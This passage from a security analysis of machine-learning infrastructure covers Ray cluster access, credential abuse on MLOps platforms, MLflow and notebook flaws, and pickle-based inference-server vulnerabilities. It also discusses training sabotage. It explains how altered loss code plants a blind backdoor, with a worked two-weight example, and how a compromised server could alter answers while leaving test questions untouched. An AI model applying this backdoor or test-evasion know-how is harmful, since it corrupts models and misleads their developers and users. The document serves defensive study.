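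| Ray stops an approved job when the request comes from an outsider | H5 | Possible according to Bishop Fox |

The first two actions have different causes. In the ShadowRay campaigns, Ray received no information about who had submitted a job. In the browser attack, it received some information, but the attacker had falsified it. Better browser detection would have helped only with the second problem, whereas a token addresses both.

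The third action depends on how Ray reserves machines. If an intruder's job has reserved 60 of a cluster's 100 GPUs, an approved job that needs 50 has to wait, even though Ray is scheduling correctly. The cluster's owner may assume the delay only means that the cluster is busy.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also report that attackers often killed legitimate work to free processors. This does not quite fit the last row, because the attackers' program killed the processes itself, without a stop command from Ray. In STPA, such a case counts as a correct command that the system fails to carry out. Requiring a token for stop requests would therefore not protect a job from malware already running on the same machine.

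### Who has to enforce the rule?

The security constraint for the first two rows is that the cluster must not run a job unless its submitter has permission. Neither Anyscale nor Oligo would object to that, but they disagree about which controller has to enforce it.

The control structure here also needs to include the network's operator, who decides which machines can send requests to the cluster. Anyscale made this operator responsible for enforcing the constraint and designed Ray to treat every request as coming from a trusted person. An operator who has not read Ray's documentation may reasonably assume that Ray checks its own users, and so may not restrict access to the cluster. The cluster can then run a stranger's code even though Ray and the network are both working as designed.

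An analyst who finds a constraint in this position should record it as unenforced, whatever the documentation says about responsibility. The next step depends on whom the analyst works for. A company that uses Ray cannot change Ray's defaults in time for the next training run, so it should close its network and turn authentication on. Ray's developers should make Ray refuse requests without a token, since they cannot configure their users' firewalls. Neither group should treat the other's promise as a control.

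Firewalls and Ray's token check each lack some of the information needed to block unauthorized jobs. A firewall can identify where a request comes from but usually not which person or web page caused it, so it could not have stopped the attack through a developer's browser. Ray can check a token but can't detect whether it was stolen. According to Ray's documentation, the token doesn't expire, and it travels unencrypted unless the administrator adds encryption. Saglam's 2026 post describes isolation and authentication as "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", which is closer to Oligo's position than Anyscale was in 2023.

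Even with both defences in place, Ray cannot distinguish between users, because everyone who uses the cluster shares one token. Malicious code in an approved job may also be able to read the token and submit more jobs. On Kubernetes, Ray can instead use the Kubernetes permission system, in which an administrator grants access to particular users. This limits what someone can do with a stolen credential and makes the credential easier to revoke. But checking who submitted a job, by this or any other method, does not make the job's code trustworthy.

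Companies that supply the machines can do part of the work of securing Ray. Red Hat applies a network policy to Ray clusters by default in its OpenShift AI platform, and Google Cloud advises customers to run Ray on machines without internet access. According to Anyscale, recent versions of KubeRay, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes, can set network rules and encrypt traffic between machines. Customers who rely on these features still have to check that they are active on each cluster.

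Anyscale's port-checking tool tests whether outsiders can reach the cluster. A second test is to submit a harmless job from inside the company's network without a token. If the job runs, the cluster depends entirely on the network to keep intruders out.

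## Notebooks, experiment trackers and cloud machine-learning platforms

Engineers often start training jobs without using the orchestrator directly. They run code in a notebook or press a button in a cloud console. Automated pipelines also retrain models when new data arrives. Whoever controls these tools can choose the data, code and model that the cluster uses next. The cloud platforms require a login, unlike the Ray clusters in the ShadowRay campaigns, so the main research on them is about what an attacker can do with a stolen login.

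### What a stolen login allows

IBM's X-Force Red is a team that companies hire to attack their own systems. In January 2025, its researchers Hawkins and Thompson released *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, which examined Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and BigML. They said that no public research had covered the use of stolen credentials to attack such platforms.

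In the Azure example, an attacker begins a login on his own machine and tricks a data scientist into approving it, a technique called device code phishing. He receives an access token that lets him download the models she can access. On BigML, the attacker finds a key in a public code repository and uses it to download private datasets. BigML's keys don't expire, so a key leaked long ago can still work. On Vertex AI, he takes a token from an engineer's workstation, has the platform export a model to cloud storage, and copies it from there.

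These attacks use the platforms' ordinary functions. Earlier researchers had copied models on BigML by sending queries and studying the answers, but someone with a user's key can download the model directly. Hawkins and Thompson say their white paper also demonstrates training-data poisoning. They published a tool, MLOKit, that automates the searches and downloads so companies can practise detecting them.

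*Becoming the trainer*, a follow-up by Hawkins, added Amazon's SageMaker platform and MLflow, a widely used open-source experiment tracker and model registry. The table combines the main results of both projects.

| Platform | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | A data scientist's access token | Download models; replace a model's file with one that runs the attacker's code |
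| BigML | A user's key | Download private datasets |
| Vertex AI | An engineer's access token | Export and download models |
| MLflow | A user name and password | List and download models |
| SageMaker | Read access to SageMaker and its storage | Download registered models |
| SageMaker | Read access to SageMaker, read and write access to storage | Replace a model's file with one that runs the attacker's code |
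| SageMaker | Full administrative access to SageMaker | Add a startup script to a notebook and control its machine |

The MLflow password came from a notebook on Azure, where a data scientist had typed it in plain text so her code could send results to the tracker. A login to Azure therefore also gave access to the MLflow registry, which ran separately.

In another scenario, the attacker finds a token for the company's code repository on a shared drive and uses it to change a file in a training project. The training environment automatically fetches the new code and runs it on a SageMaker machine, so the attacker can run commands there without a SageMaker account. The attacker can then read environment variables, which often include credentials for the tracker or the company's data stores.

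Hawkins says he and his colleagues carried out the follow-up's scenarios in tests for clients, which makes the scenarios more realistic than laboratory demonstrations. However, he doesn't report how often such attacks succeed, and IBM sells these tests. Neither publication describes criminals using these methods to steal or alter a model.

### A new file under an approved name

Hawkins uses "model poisoning" to mean replacing a model's file, though the term usually means changing how a model behaves. In his tests, the new file opened a connection that gave the attacker a command line on the machine that loaded it. This worked because the models were in pickle format, which can run code during loading. The simplest version of the attack replaces the whole file, so the model would stop working and someone would probably notice. Hawkins points out that an attacker could instead add the code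 to a working model.

To replace a model on SageMaker, he needed write access to the storage but only read access to SageMaker itself. The file behind a registry entry could therefore change while the entry kept the same name, version number and approval. A company might restrict who can approve models and still let every data scientist overwrite the approved files.

A format that holds only numbers would have prevented the attacker from running code this way, but not from substituting different weights, which the server would have loaded as the approved model.

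### Notebook output that could run code

In 2024 the security company JFrog studied six open-source MLOps platforms and reported more than 20 vulnerabilities in machine-learning software. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) explains how one of them, CVE-2024-27132, let an attacker run code through MLflow and JupyterLab, a notebook program.

JupyterLab runs in a web browser. When a user's code outputs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages, the browser runs it. JupyterLab did not isolate that JavaScript from the rest of the notebook, so it could add a new cell, fill it with Python code and run it. To exploit this, an attacker would ordinarily have needed the user to run untrusted code. But MLflow did not filter the text it displayed from "recipes", settings files that describe a training workflow and should be harmless. Running a stranger's recipe in a notebook could therefore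 run the stranger's code on the machine that hosted the notebook.

JFrog distinguishes between "implementation" vulnerabilities, which a developer can fix, and "inherent" ones, which come from how a tool or format is designed. MLflow's missing filter is an implementation vulnerability. A notebook's ability to run JavaScript from its output is inherent, so a scanner that checks for known flaws won't report it. JFrog advises treating any similar filtering error in a machine-learning library as a way to run code. It also released an extension that isolates notebook output.

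Datasets could also carry code. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets used to run a script from the dataset's repository by default, though many users probably thought they were only downloading data. Since version 2.20.0, released in 2024, users have had to give explicit permission before a script runs.

### Mining through Kubeflow dashboards

Kubeflow is a set of tools for running machine-learning work on Kubernetes. In April 2020 Microsoft's security staff noticed the same suspicious image, containing a cryptocurrency miner, on many clusters. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft warns of cryptomining attacks targeting Kubeflow on Kubernetes* (2020) reports that users had changed Kubeflow's settings. Vumetric's *Microsoft Identifies Attack Targeting Kubeflow Environments* (2020) quotes Microsoft as explaining that putting the service on the internet gave users direct access to its dashboard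 but also let anyone else use it. An intruder could, for example, create a notebook server and use it to start a miner.

A second campaign followed in May 2021, which Weizman (2021) reported for Microsoft in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*. The attackers created new pipelines on many clusters at the same time, which suggested to Weizman that they had scanned for targets in advance (The Record, 2021).

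The Hacker News (2021) reports that these pipelines used genuine images from the official account of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, but ran commands that mined cryptocurrency. The Record instead describes a modified version of TensorFlow. If the images were genuine, a cluster that accepted only approved images could still have run the miner. Reviewing an image limits the software a job starts with, but the submitter still chooses the commands it runs, so the orchestrator also needs to check the submitter and the commands.

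### MLflow and notebooks in 2025 and 2026

JFrog found in 2024 that many platforms either had no authentication or expected users to add it themselves. It counted 38 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in MLflow in two years, far more than in Jenkins, an older tool for building software. JFrog's explanation is that the platforms are new and their developers lack security expertise. Some of the difference may also reflect how many researchers were looking for flaws in MLflow.

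The security company Pentest-Tools lists three further MLflow vulnerabilities. One from October 2025 let an outsider run code without logging in (*MLflow Tracking Server*), one from May 2026 let attackers bypass authentication (*MLflow &lt; 3.10.0*), and one from October 2026 allowed code execution through deserialisation (*MLflow &lt; 3.17.0*). None of the three was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws when Pentest-Tools compiled the entries.

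CVE-2026-64849 was published on 17 August 2026 and added to the catalogue within two days. The flaw is in MLflow's webhooks, which send messages to a chosen web address when something happens to a model. Rapid7 (2026) explains that MLflow checked the address a user entered but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could enter an address that passed the check but redirected to the cloud's metadata service, where a machine can obtain its own credentials. Outsiders can't reach this service, but the MLflow server can, and it passed the response back to the attacker.

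MLflow's developers had already tried to close this route. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in the same feature, where MLflow did not check the address at all. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the August attackers could bypass a protection added in version 3.10.0. According to the security company WatchTowr, attackers began using the new flaw within hours of it getting a CVE number, and stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Version 3.15.0 fixes the new flaw.

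An MLflow server with authentication enabled would have rejected these requests unless the attacker had a login. But two years after JFrog's warning, authentication was still off by default, and an administrator had to enable it, as with Ray's first token check.

The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking attacker exploited a known flaw in Marimo, a notebook program for Python. The campaign involved several products and more than 460 targets, so that total is a poor guide to how many notebooks the attacker reached.

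The August attacks on MLflow make IBM X-Force's tests more relevant because the tests started with valid credentials and the attackers obtained real ones. Some tracking servers will need a cloud account that can write to model storage, and stolen credentials for that account could be enough to replace a model. Reports of the attacks mention stolen secrets but no altered models.

### When a registry's commands become unsafe

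Four earlier hazards cover most of these cases: unreviewed code runs with training credentials (H1), a computation other than the specified one updates the weights (H2), a released model does not match its reviewed source (H3), or an unauthorised party commands the cluster (H4).

They leave a gap, because a model that was trained exactly as approved and then failed its tests would not fall under H3. Covering that case requires another hazard, H6: a model in service has not passed its tests. H6 can lead to L1, a model that behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

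| Controller | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Marks a version as ready for service when it has not passed its tests | H6 | Inferred |
| Registry | Supplies a version when someone has changed its file since approval | H3, and H1 if the file can run code | IBM's tests on Azure and SageMaker |
| Registry | Keeps supplying a version after the organisation has found a fault in it | H3 or H6 | Inferred |
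| Retraining pipeline | Starts a training job when someone has altered the data since its approval | H2 | Inferred from IBM's work on poisoning |
| Notebook | Runs a cell when a program's output, rather than the user, has added it | H1 | CVE-2024-27132 |
| Tracker | Sends a request to an internal service when an outsider has chosen the destination | H4 | CVE-2026-64849 |

The rule against training on altered data works only if someone approved the original data. JFrog describes pipelines that monitor a dataset, train a new model whenever it changes, test the model and deploy it if it passes. In such a pipeline, anyone who can edit the dataset can start a training job, even without permission to submit jobs. A security constraint could require the pipeline to train only on a fixed, approved version of the data. For a model that retrains every night, an automated check could approve the new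 data by comparing it with earlier data, although an attacker who makes small changes might pass the check.

To withdraw a bad version of a model, an organisation needs to know which inference servers have loaded it, because they can keep using the weights even after its "ready" label is removed. The organisation also needs a safe version to return to. In one of JFrog's scenarios, an attacker takes over a registry and adds malicious code to every model in it, so rolling back to last month's version would not help. The organisation could instead restore a copy of the approved model from storage that the registry's own account cannot change.

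### A false approval and a false score

Suppose a company requires a model to score at least 90 per cent on its tests, and a new version scores 84. An attacker using an engineer's stolen login could still mark that version as ready, and the command would appear to come from the engineer.

An attacker who can edit the tracker could instead change the score from 84 to 93. The engineer would then approve the model herself, based on the false score. Alternatively, the attacker could lower the recorded score of the model already in service, which would make a poor replacement look like an improvement.

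The registry's log would show an approval from the engineer's account in both cases, so investigators could ask her whether she approved the model. They should look for a stolen credential if she didn't, and at the number she relied on if she did.

The two attacks also need different defences. A stronger login or a second person's approval makes a false command harder to issue. Neither helps against a changed score, because the engineer's login is genuine and the second approver would read the same record. The company needs a score that the attacker can't edit. For example, a separate job could test the stored weights again just before release and compare the result with the tracker's record. This check is reliable only if the trainer's account can't change the job, its test data or its results.

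None of the scenarios in Hawkins's follow-up involves a changed score. The notebook password he describes might have let an attacker change one, since the notebook used it to send results to MLflow. A changed score would get past an automated pipeline at least as easily as it would get past an engineer, because the pipeline only checks whether the score is above the threshold, while an engineer might wonder why it had jumped.

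### Separate rights to train, approve and deploy

These cases support a rule that no single credential may train, approve and deploy a model. A training job could read approved data and add new model versions to the registry, but could not overwrite old versions or mark any version as ready. Approvers could change a version's status but not its weights or scores. The deployment system could read only approved versions.

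Many organisations already divide the work this way. JFrog describes data scientists creating models and machine-learning engineers promoting some of them to production. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, adds privacy teams and compliance officers, and warns that attackers can exploit differences between the access rules of separate tools. In the SageMaker test, for example, the rights to the registry did not match the rights to its storage. The organisation has to check what each account can do across all its tools, including with any passwords saved in notebooks.

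Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Vertex AI user with permission to run custom training jobs could gain further permissions by putting code into one. Companies therefore need to limit the permissions of the account the job runs under, as well as those of the person who starts it.

Separate roles may be impractical for a team of two or three people, and nightly retraining can't always wait for a person's approval. An automated approver can replace that person if it runs under its own credentials and the training job can't change its rules. Separation still fails if an attacker takes over an account that administers all the others, as happened at LiteLLM.

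### A signed link from run to model

Separation of rights limits who can change a model, but it doesn't let a server detect a change. Hawkins recommends integrity checks for stored models. One such check uses a signed record of the finished weights' hash and the code version, data version and settings that produced them. The separate test job signs its score together with the same hash. The registry then accepts an approval only for that hash, and the inference server checks the model file against it before loading.

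The comparison has to happen before loading, or a malicious file could run its code first. With this check, the server would have rejected the replaced files in the Azure and SageMaker tests. A changed score in the tracker would no longer match the signed one.

If the training program holds the signing key, malicious code in any of its dependencies can sign a false record of the run. A separate service should therefore sign the record, using the orchestrator's information about which image and data the job received. That service can confirm which file the run produced, but it would still sign the resulting weights if a compromised package had altered the training itself.

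## Inference servers: an unsafe message format copied across projects

Checking a model's hash before loading it confirms that an inference server started with the approved weights, but an attacker can still take over the server program while it runs. In 2024 and 2025, security researchers found that several widely used inference servers would run code that arrived in a network message. Developers had copied some of the faulty code between projects.

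### Messages between processes

Many models are too large for one GPU. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, while many of the GPUs used to serve models have 80 gigabytes of memory. The serving software therefore splits the model across GPUs and usually runs a separate process for each GPU. Another process receives users' requests, and a scheduler groups them to keep the GPUs busy. Some systems also use one set of machines to read the prompt and another to write the answer, which engineers call disaggregated serving.

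These processes constantly exchange messages, and many projects send them with the open-source library ZeroMQ. If the processes run on different machines, the receiving process has to open a network port.

Several projects encoded these messages with pickle, the format that can make an untrusted checkpoint dangerous to load. Pickle handles most kinds of Python object, so developers don't have to design a format for each type of message. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, explains that a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as its data. Python follows those instructions while decoding. The instructions in a legitimate message might call a function that assembles a table of numbers, but an attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands.

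Checking a message's type after unpickling it is too late, because unpickling can already have run an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, an entry in the US national vulnerability database, describes such a flaw in LMDeploy, a serving toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory. LMDeploy received messages with `recv_pyobj()`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that receives and unpickles a message in one step, and only then checked that each message was of the expected type.

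### ShadowMQ

In 2024 Oligo Security, which had uncovered the ShadowRay attacks, noticed the same function in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Anyone who could reach the port could send a pickle. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers and published the results in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The table shows the situation at that time, with some version details from CybersecAsia.

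| Software | Vulnerability | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data, in version 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default; the old engine stayed vulnerable |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on the sender of each message in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
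| SGLang | None listed | Fixed it incompletely |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | None listed | Had not fixed it |

The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo also reports that Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The flaw in Meta's software was the first one Oligo found, but its report doesn't show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta, although The Hacker News (2025) traces the whole pattern to that flaw. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently because `recv_pyobj()` is convenient. Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about such functions and that coding assistants tend to repeat common examples, safe or not.

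Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet, which it recognised by the bytes that ZeroMQ sends when a connection starts. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in use. The opening bytes don't show whether a program unpickles what it receives, so the number of vulnerable servers is unknown.

### More flaws at SGLang and elsewhere

The same mistake recurred in several parts of SGLang. In March 2026, CERT/CC announced two more pickle flaws that let outsiders run code, one of them in the part that generates images and other media. A third was in a script for replaying crash records. An Orca Security researcher found the flaws during an audit of serving software, and version 0.5.10 fixed all three.

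In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another unsafe port, which by default accepted connections from any network the machine was on. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a flaw in a fourth component of the program. Neither flaw had a patch when CERT/CC published it. By July the maintainers had begun moving SGLang's messages to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

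Researchers also found pickle combined with an open ZeroMQ port in other projects. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754 · Kvcache Ai · Transformers* (2026) lists it in KTransformers, and Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* gives 0.16.0 as the first safe version of LMDeploy. In October, The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported a case in LMCache, which stores partial results so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. No fixed version existed at the time. LMCache's server normally accepts messages only from its own machine, but the project's example Kubernetes setup opened it to every network interface. The server then relied on network restrictions to block outsiders, as Ray does.

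### A second route, through NVIDIA's Triton

An attacker can get the same control over a server without pickle. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025, describes three flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. This server is unrelated to the Triton compiler that PyTorch uses. When it runs a Python model, one process handles the requests and another runs the model. The two processes communicate through a region of shared memory, and the design relies on outsiders not knowing the region's name.

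Wiz's researchers sent Triton an oversized request, and it returned an error message that included the name of its internal shared memory region. Triton also lets users pass in data through their own shared memory, but it didn't check that a region belonged to the user who named it. An attacker could therefore register the internal region and use ordinary requests to read and change the messages in it. Wiz says this could lead to full control of the server, and has withheld the details of the last step.

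Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released fixes on 4 August in version 25.07. Two days later, GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, recorded an official US assessment that nobody was known to be exploiting the first of the three flaws, CVE-2025-23319.

In the control structure drawn earlier, the inference server's process model included the assumption that internal messages come from its own processes. ShadowMQ and the Triton flaws both make that assumption false. A safer message format would have fixed only ShadowMQ, because the attacker in Wiz's Triton chain writes directly into memory that the processes trust.

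### Attacks confirmed in 2026

On 8 November 2026, an attacker ran code on an inference server at NEAR AI, a company that offers private access to models. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker got in through SGLang but doesn't identify the flaw, so the attack may not have involved pickle. The attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and could have watched requests as the server processed them.

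Some of those requests used a confidential mode, in which hardware hides data even from the people who run the machine. That protection didn't help because the attacker was inside the protected program. NEAR AI publishes its code so that anyone can verify what is running. That check would presumably have passed, since the vulnerable copy of SGLang was the one NEAR AI meant to run.

Attackers can also exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy LMDeploy server in April, 12 hours and 31 minutes after a public advisory appeared. LMDeploy fetched any image address a user supplied, much as MLflow's webhooks followed redirects, and the attacker used this to request cloud credentials and look for databases on the internal network. The attacker also tried a command that disconnects the engines of a disaggregated server. Because the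 target was a decoy, the attack doesn't establish that any company suffered a loss.

Separately from the two malicious releases, attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM's gateway. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), anyone with even a low-privilege key could make the gateway run commands. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that targeted this flaw. Most of the victims seemed to be running vulnerable AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama, a program for running models locally. The attackers used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and find more victims.

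### What a compromised server could do

A ShadowMQ attacker gets in when *the inference server decodes a pickled message without verifying the sender [H1, H4]*. H4 is the hazard that an unauthorised party commands the cluster. H1 concerns unreviewed code running with training credentials. An inference server shouldn't need those credentials, but Sysdig says that such servers often have broad cloud permissions that cover training datasets as well as models.

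An attacker who gets inside controls what users receive. This adds a seventh hazard, H7, in which users receive answers that the approved model and its filters would not have given. H7 can lead to a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend (L1) and to harm to outsiders (L4). The table also uses H3, a released model that does not match its reviewed source, and H5, a cluster that cannot run approved jobs.

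| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The server returns an answer when someone has altered it | H7 | Possible according to Wiz |
| The server loads a model when the organisation has approved a different one | H3, H7 | Inferred |
| The server does not apply a filter when an answer needs one | H7 | Inferred |
| The server sends part of an answer before the filter has checked it | H7 | Inferred |
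| The server disconnects one of its engines when an outsider asks | H5 | Attempted on Sysdig's decoy |

The reports of the 2026 attacks describe stolen data, mining and scanning, but no altered answers. Attackers may find altering answers less profitable. Altered answers may also have gone unreported because they are hard to notice, while a miner slows the machine down.

Running the filter on a separate machine would make the third action harder, as long as every answer has to pass through that machine. The filter would still have to assess each answer by its content, and it might miss a false one that looked harmless.

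### Why the earlier tests give no warning

Suppose a model passes its tests on Monday and an attacker takes over the server on Wednesday. Monday's score still correctly describes the weights, which haven't changed. If the attacker alters the model's answers, the organisation's records won't change. The registry will also still list the approved model if the attacker loads a different one, and the server can report the approved name. A test of the filter likewise applies only to the program that was running on the day of the test.

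Repeating the tests on the live service would catch a crude change, but the attacker sees every request and could leave answers to known test questions unchanged. A better check is to record a random sample of ordinary requests and answers outside the server, then rerun the requests on a clean copy. If the attacker changes one answer in 1,000, a sample of 500 has about a 39 per cent chance of including a changed answer, and a sample of 3,000 about 95 per cent.

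The organisation would still have to recognise the changed answer. Language models' output is usually partly random, so two uncompromised servers can answer the same question differently. The check also requires keeping some users' conversations, which would be hard to reconcile with a service like NEAR AI's confidential mode.

### One flaw behind several boxes

A company might run vLLM and keep SGLang as a backup, or use one to check the other. A control structure shows them as two controllers with no arrow between them, which suggests that they would fail independently. If they did, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, both would be compromised in 0.25 per cent of years. If the whole risk came from the same copied file, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent, because an attacker who could exploit one could exploit the other, which engineers call a common-cause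 failure.

An analyst using STPA-Sec can find such a failure when searching for causes, but only if they know which controllers share code. For packages, the dependency list shows this. SecWest's *BadHost* describes a flaw in Starlette, a Python web framework, that researchers discovered while auditing vLLM. The flaw let attackers bypass security checks in programs built on Starlette, including LiteLLM. Help Net Security reports that it could allow the attack on LiteLLM's gateway to work without a key. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA had added a Starlette flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by September.

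Starlette's developers could fix BadHost once, in version 1.0.1, and projects that used Starlette could upgrade. Copied code is harder to track because a copied file has no version number of its own and doesn't appear in a dependency list. Adding the vLLM flaw to a scanner would not have made it flag SGLang, and the vLLM fix left SGLang's copy vulnerable. An analyst should therefore search the source of every controller for the dangerous operation, such as unpickling data from a network port, and record the matches on the diagram.

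### What a safe format costs

The server must therefore decode network messages only from formats that cannot carry code, and it must verify the sender before acting on a message.

TensorRT-LLM's fix addresses the second constraint with an HMAC, a short value that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the values differ. Adding an HMAC requires fewer changes than switching to a new format, but the processes have to share the key. If the messages are still pickles, an attacker who takes over one process can use its key to run code in the others.

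A data-only format isn't enough by itself either. The disconnect command the attacker tried on LMDeploy was an ordinary web request with no pickle in it, and LMDeploy did not authenticate the sender by default.

The main drawback of replacing pickle is the programming work. JSON and msgpack handle numbers, text and lists, but developers have to write conversions for more complicated objects and update the sender and receiver together. The conversions may also slow down a program whose users care a great deal about speed. Oligo reports that Meta and Modular switched quickly. SGLang had not finished eight months after the ShadowMQ report, which suggests that the amount of work depends heavily on how many parts of a program rely on pickle.

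Some features depend on sending code. SGLang lets users supply their own Python object to adjust how the model chooses its next word, and CERT/CC's May advisory lists this option as another way to run code on the server. A data-only format would rule out the feature in its current form. Administrators could instead install a set of approved functions for users to select by name, but researchers would then have to ask an administrator to add any new function they wanted to try.

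## Sabotage of the training computation: ByteDance in 2024 and laboratory experiments

Malicious software in a training job can steal credentials or mine cryptocurrency, but it could also change what the model learns. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, accused one of its interns of interfering with training.

ByteDance confirmed on 19 October that it had fired the intern for having "maliciously interfered" with model training, as Rogelberg (2024) reports in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*. It had dismissed the intern in August. According to the South China Morning Post, the company said the episode had not affected its commercial projects, online operations or large language models.

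Much larger claims were already circulating on Chinese social media. *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* describes posts claiming that the intern had altered code, disrupted a training run on more than 8,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that ByteDance denied both that the damage exceeded $10 million and that the interference affected a system with thousands of GPUs.

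In November ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July because of a grievance over how resources were allocated. The October rumours had included the same claims about the code and the grievance, but the scale of damage they described does not match the sum claimed, although that sum is not a measurement of the damage.

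Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) links the case to the training of large language models, though ByteDance had said its large language models were unaffected. Both accounts could be true if the research project trained a language model separate from the company's official ones.

How the tampering worked is unconfirmed. Altered code could have crashed jobs, slowed them down or corrupted what the model learned. Crashes would make this a case of H5 (the cluster cannot run approved jobs), while corrupted learning would make it a case of H2 (a computation other than the specified one updates the weights). The case is evidence that a company believed an insider had sabotaged its training, but not that anyone has secretly changed a model's behaviour this way. The evidence that such a change is possible comes from laboratory experiments.

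### The training step as a command

A training program issues one command over and over, which replaces the current weights with slightly different ones. In its simplest form, the command is:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g(θ(t), B(t))

θ(t) is the model's weights after t steps, and B(t) is a batch, a small group of training examples. The program runs the model on the batch and calculates the loss, a number that rises as the model's outputs get worse. The gradient g gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The program multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, which sets the step size, and subtracts the result from the weights to lower the loss. Training programs for large models usually use more elaborate versions of this rule, but they need the same inputs.

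An attacker who controls some of the software can tamper with any term.

| Term | Possible tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| θ(0), the starting weights | Draw them from random numbers that the attacker controls | The weights contain a pattern that only the attacker knows |
| η | Raise or lower it | Training never settles, or makes little progress |
| g | Change the loss behind it | The model also learns the attacker's task |
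| B(t) | Choose which examples come next | The model becomes less accurate or gains a hidden behaviour |
| θ(t+1) | Edit the weights after the calculation | The model contains whatever the attacker wrote into it |

Changing the learning rate is the crudest option. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is θ², so the gradient is 2θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the weight by 20 per cent, towards the best value of zero. With a rate of 1.1, each step turns θ into −1.2θ, and the weight grows without limit. An engineer would soon notice this, but changes to the other terms can be much harder to see.

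### A changed loss

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, set out to plant a backdoor by altering only the code that calculates the loss. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They assumed the attacker could get code into a shared library but would never see the training data, the run or the finished model. Someone who hijacks a package release has roughly the same access.

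During training, the altered code copies examples from the batch, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's preferred answer. It then returns a combined loss:

ℓ_blind = α₀·ℓ_m + α₁·ℓ_m* + α₂·ℓ_ev

The term ℓ_m is the loss on the model's real task, and ℓ_m* is the loss on the triggered copies. An optional term, ℓ_ev, penalises signs that a backdoor detector would look for. The right balance between the terms depends on data and a model that the attacker never sees, so the code calculates the coefficients during the run. It computes a gradient for each loss, then chooses the non-negative coefficients, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as small as possible.

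A model with two weights illustrates how this can plant a backdoor. The model scores payments for fraud by calculating a + b·m, where m is 1 if the payment's reference contains a certain mark and 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, every payment is fraudulent, so the correct score is always 1. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores every payment correctly. Its loss is therefore zero, and training without sabotage would leave the weights unchanged.

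The attacker wants marked payments to score 0. If the loss is the squared error and both coefficients stay fixed at one half, the combined loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(a + b)². At the start its gradient is 1 for each weight, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the first step lowers both weights by 0.1.

| Steps | a (score for unmarked payments) | b | a + b (score for marked payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
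| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.45 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The score for unmarked payments falls for eight steps and then recovers, because setting a = 1 and b = −1 satisfies both halves of the loss. A test after step 100 that used only unmarked payments would show almost nothing wrong.

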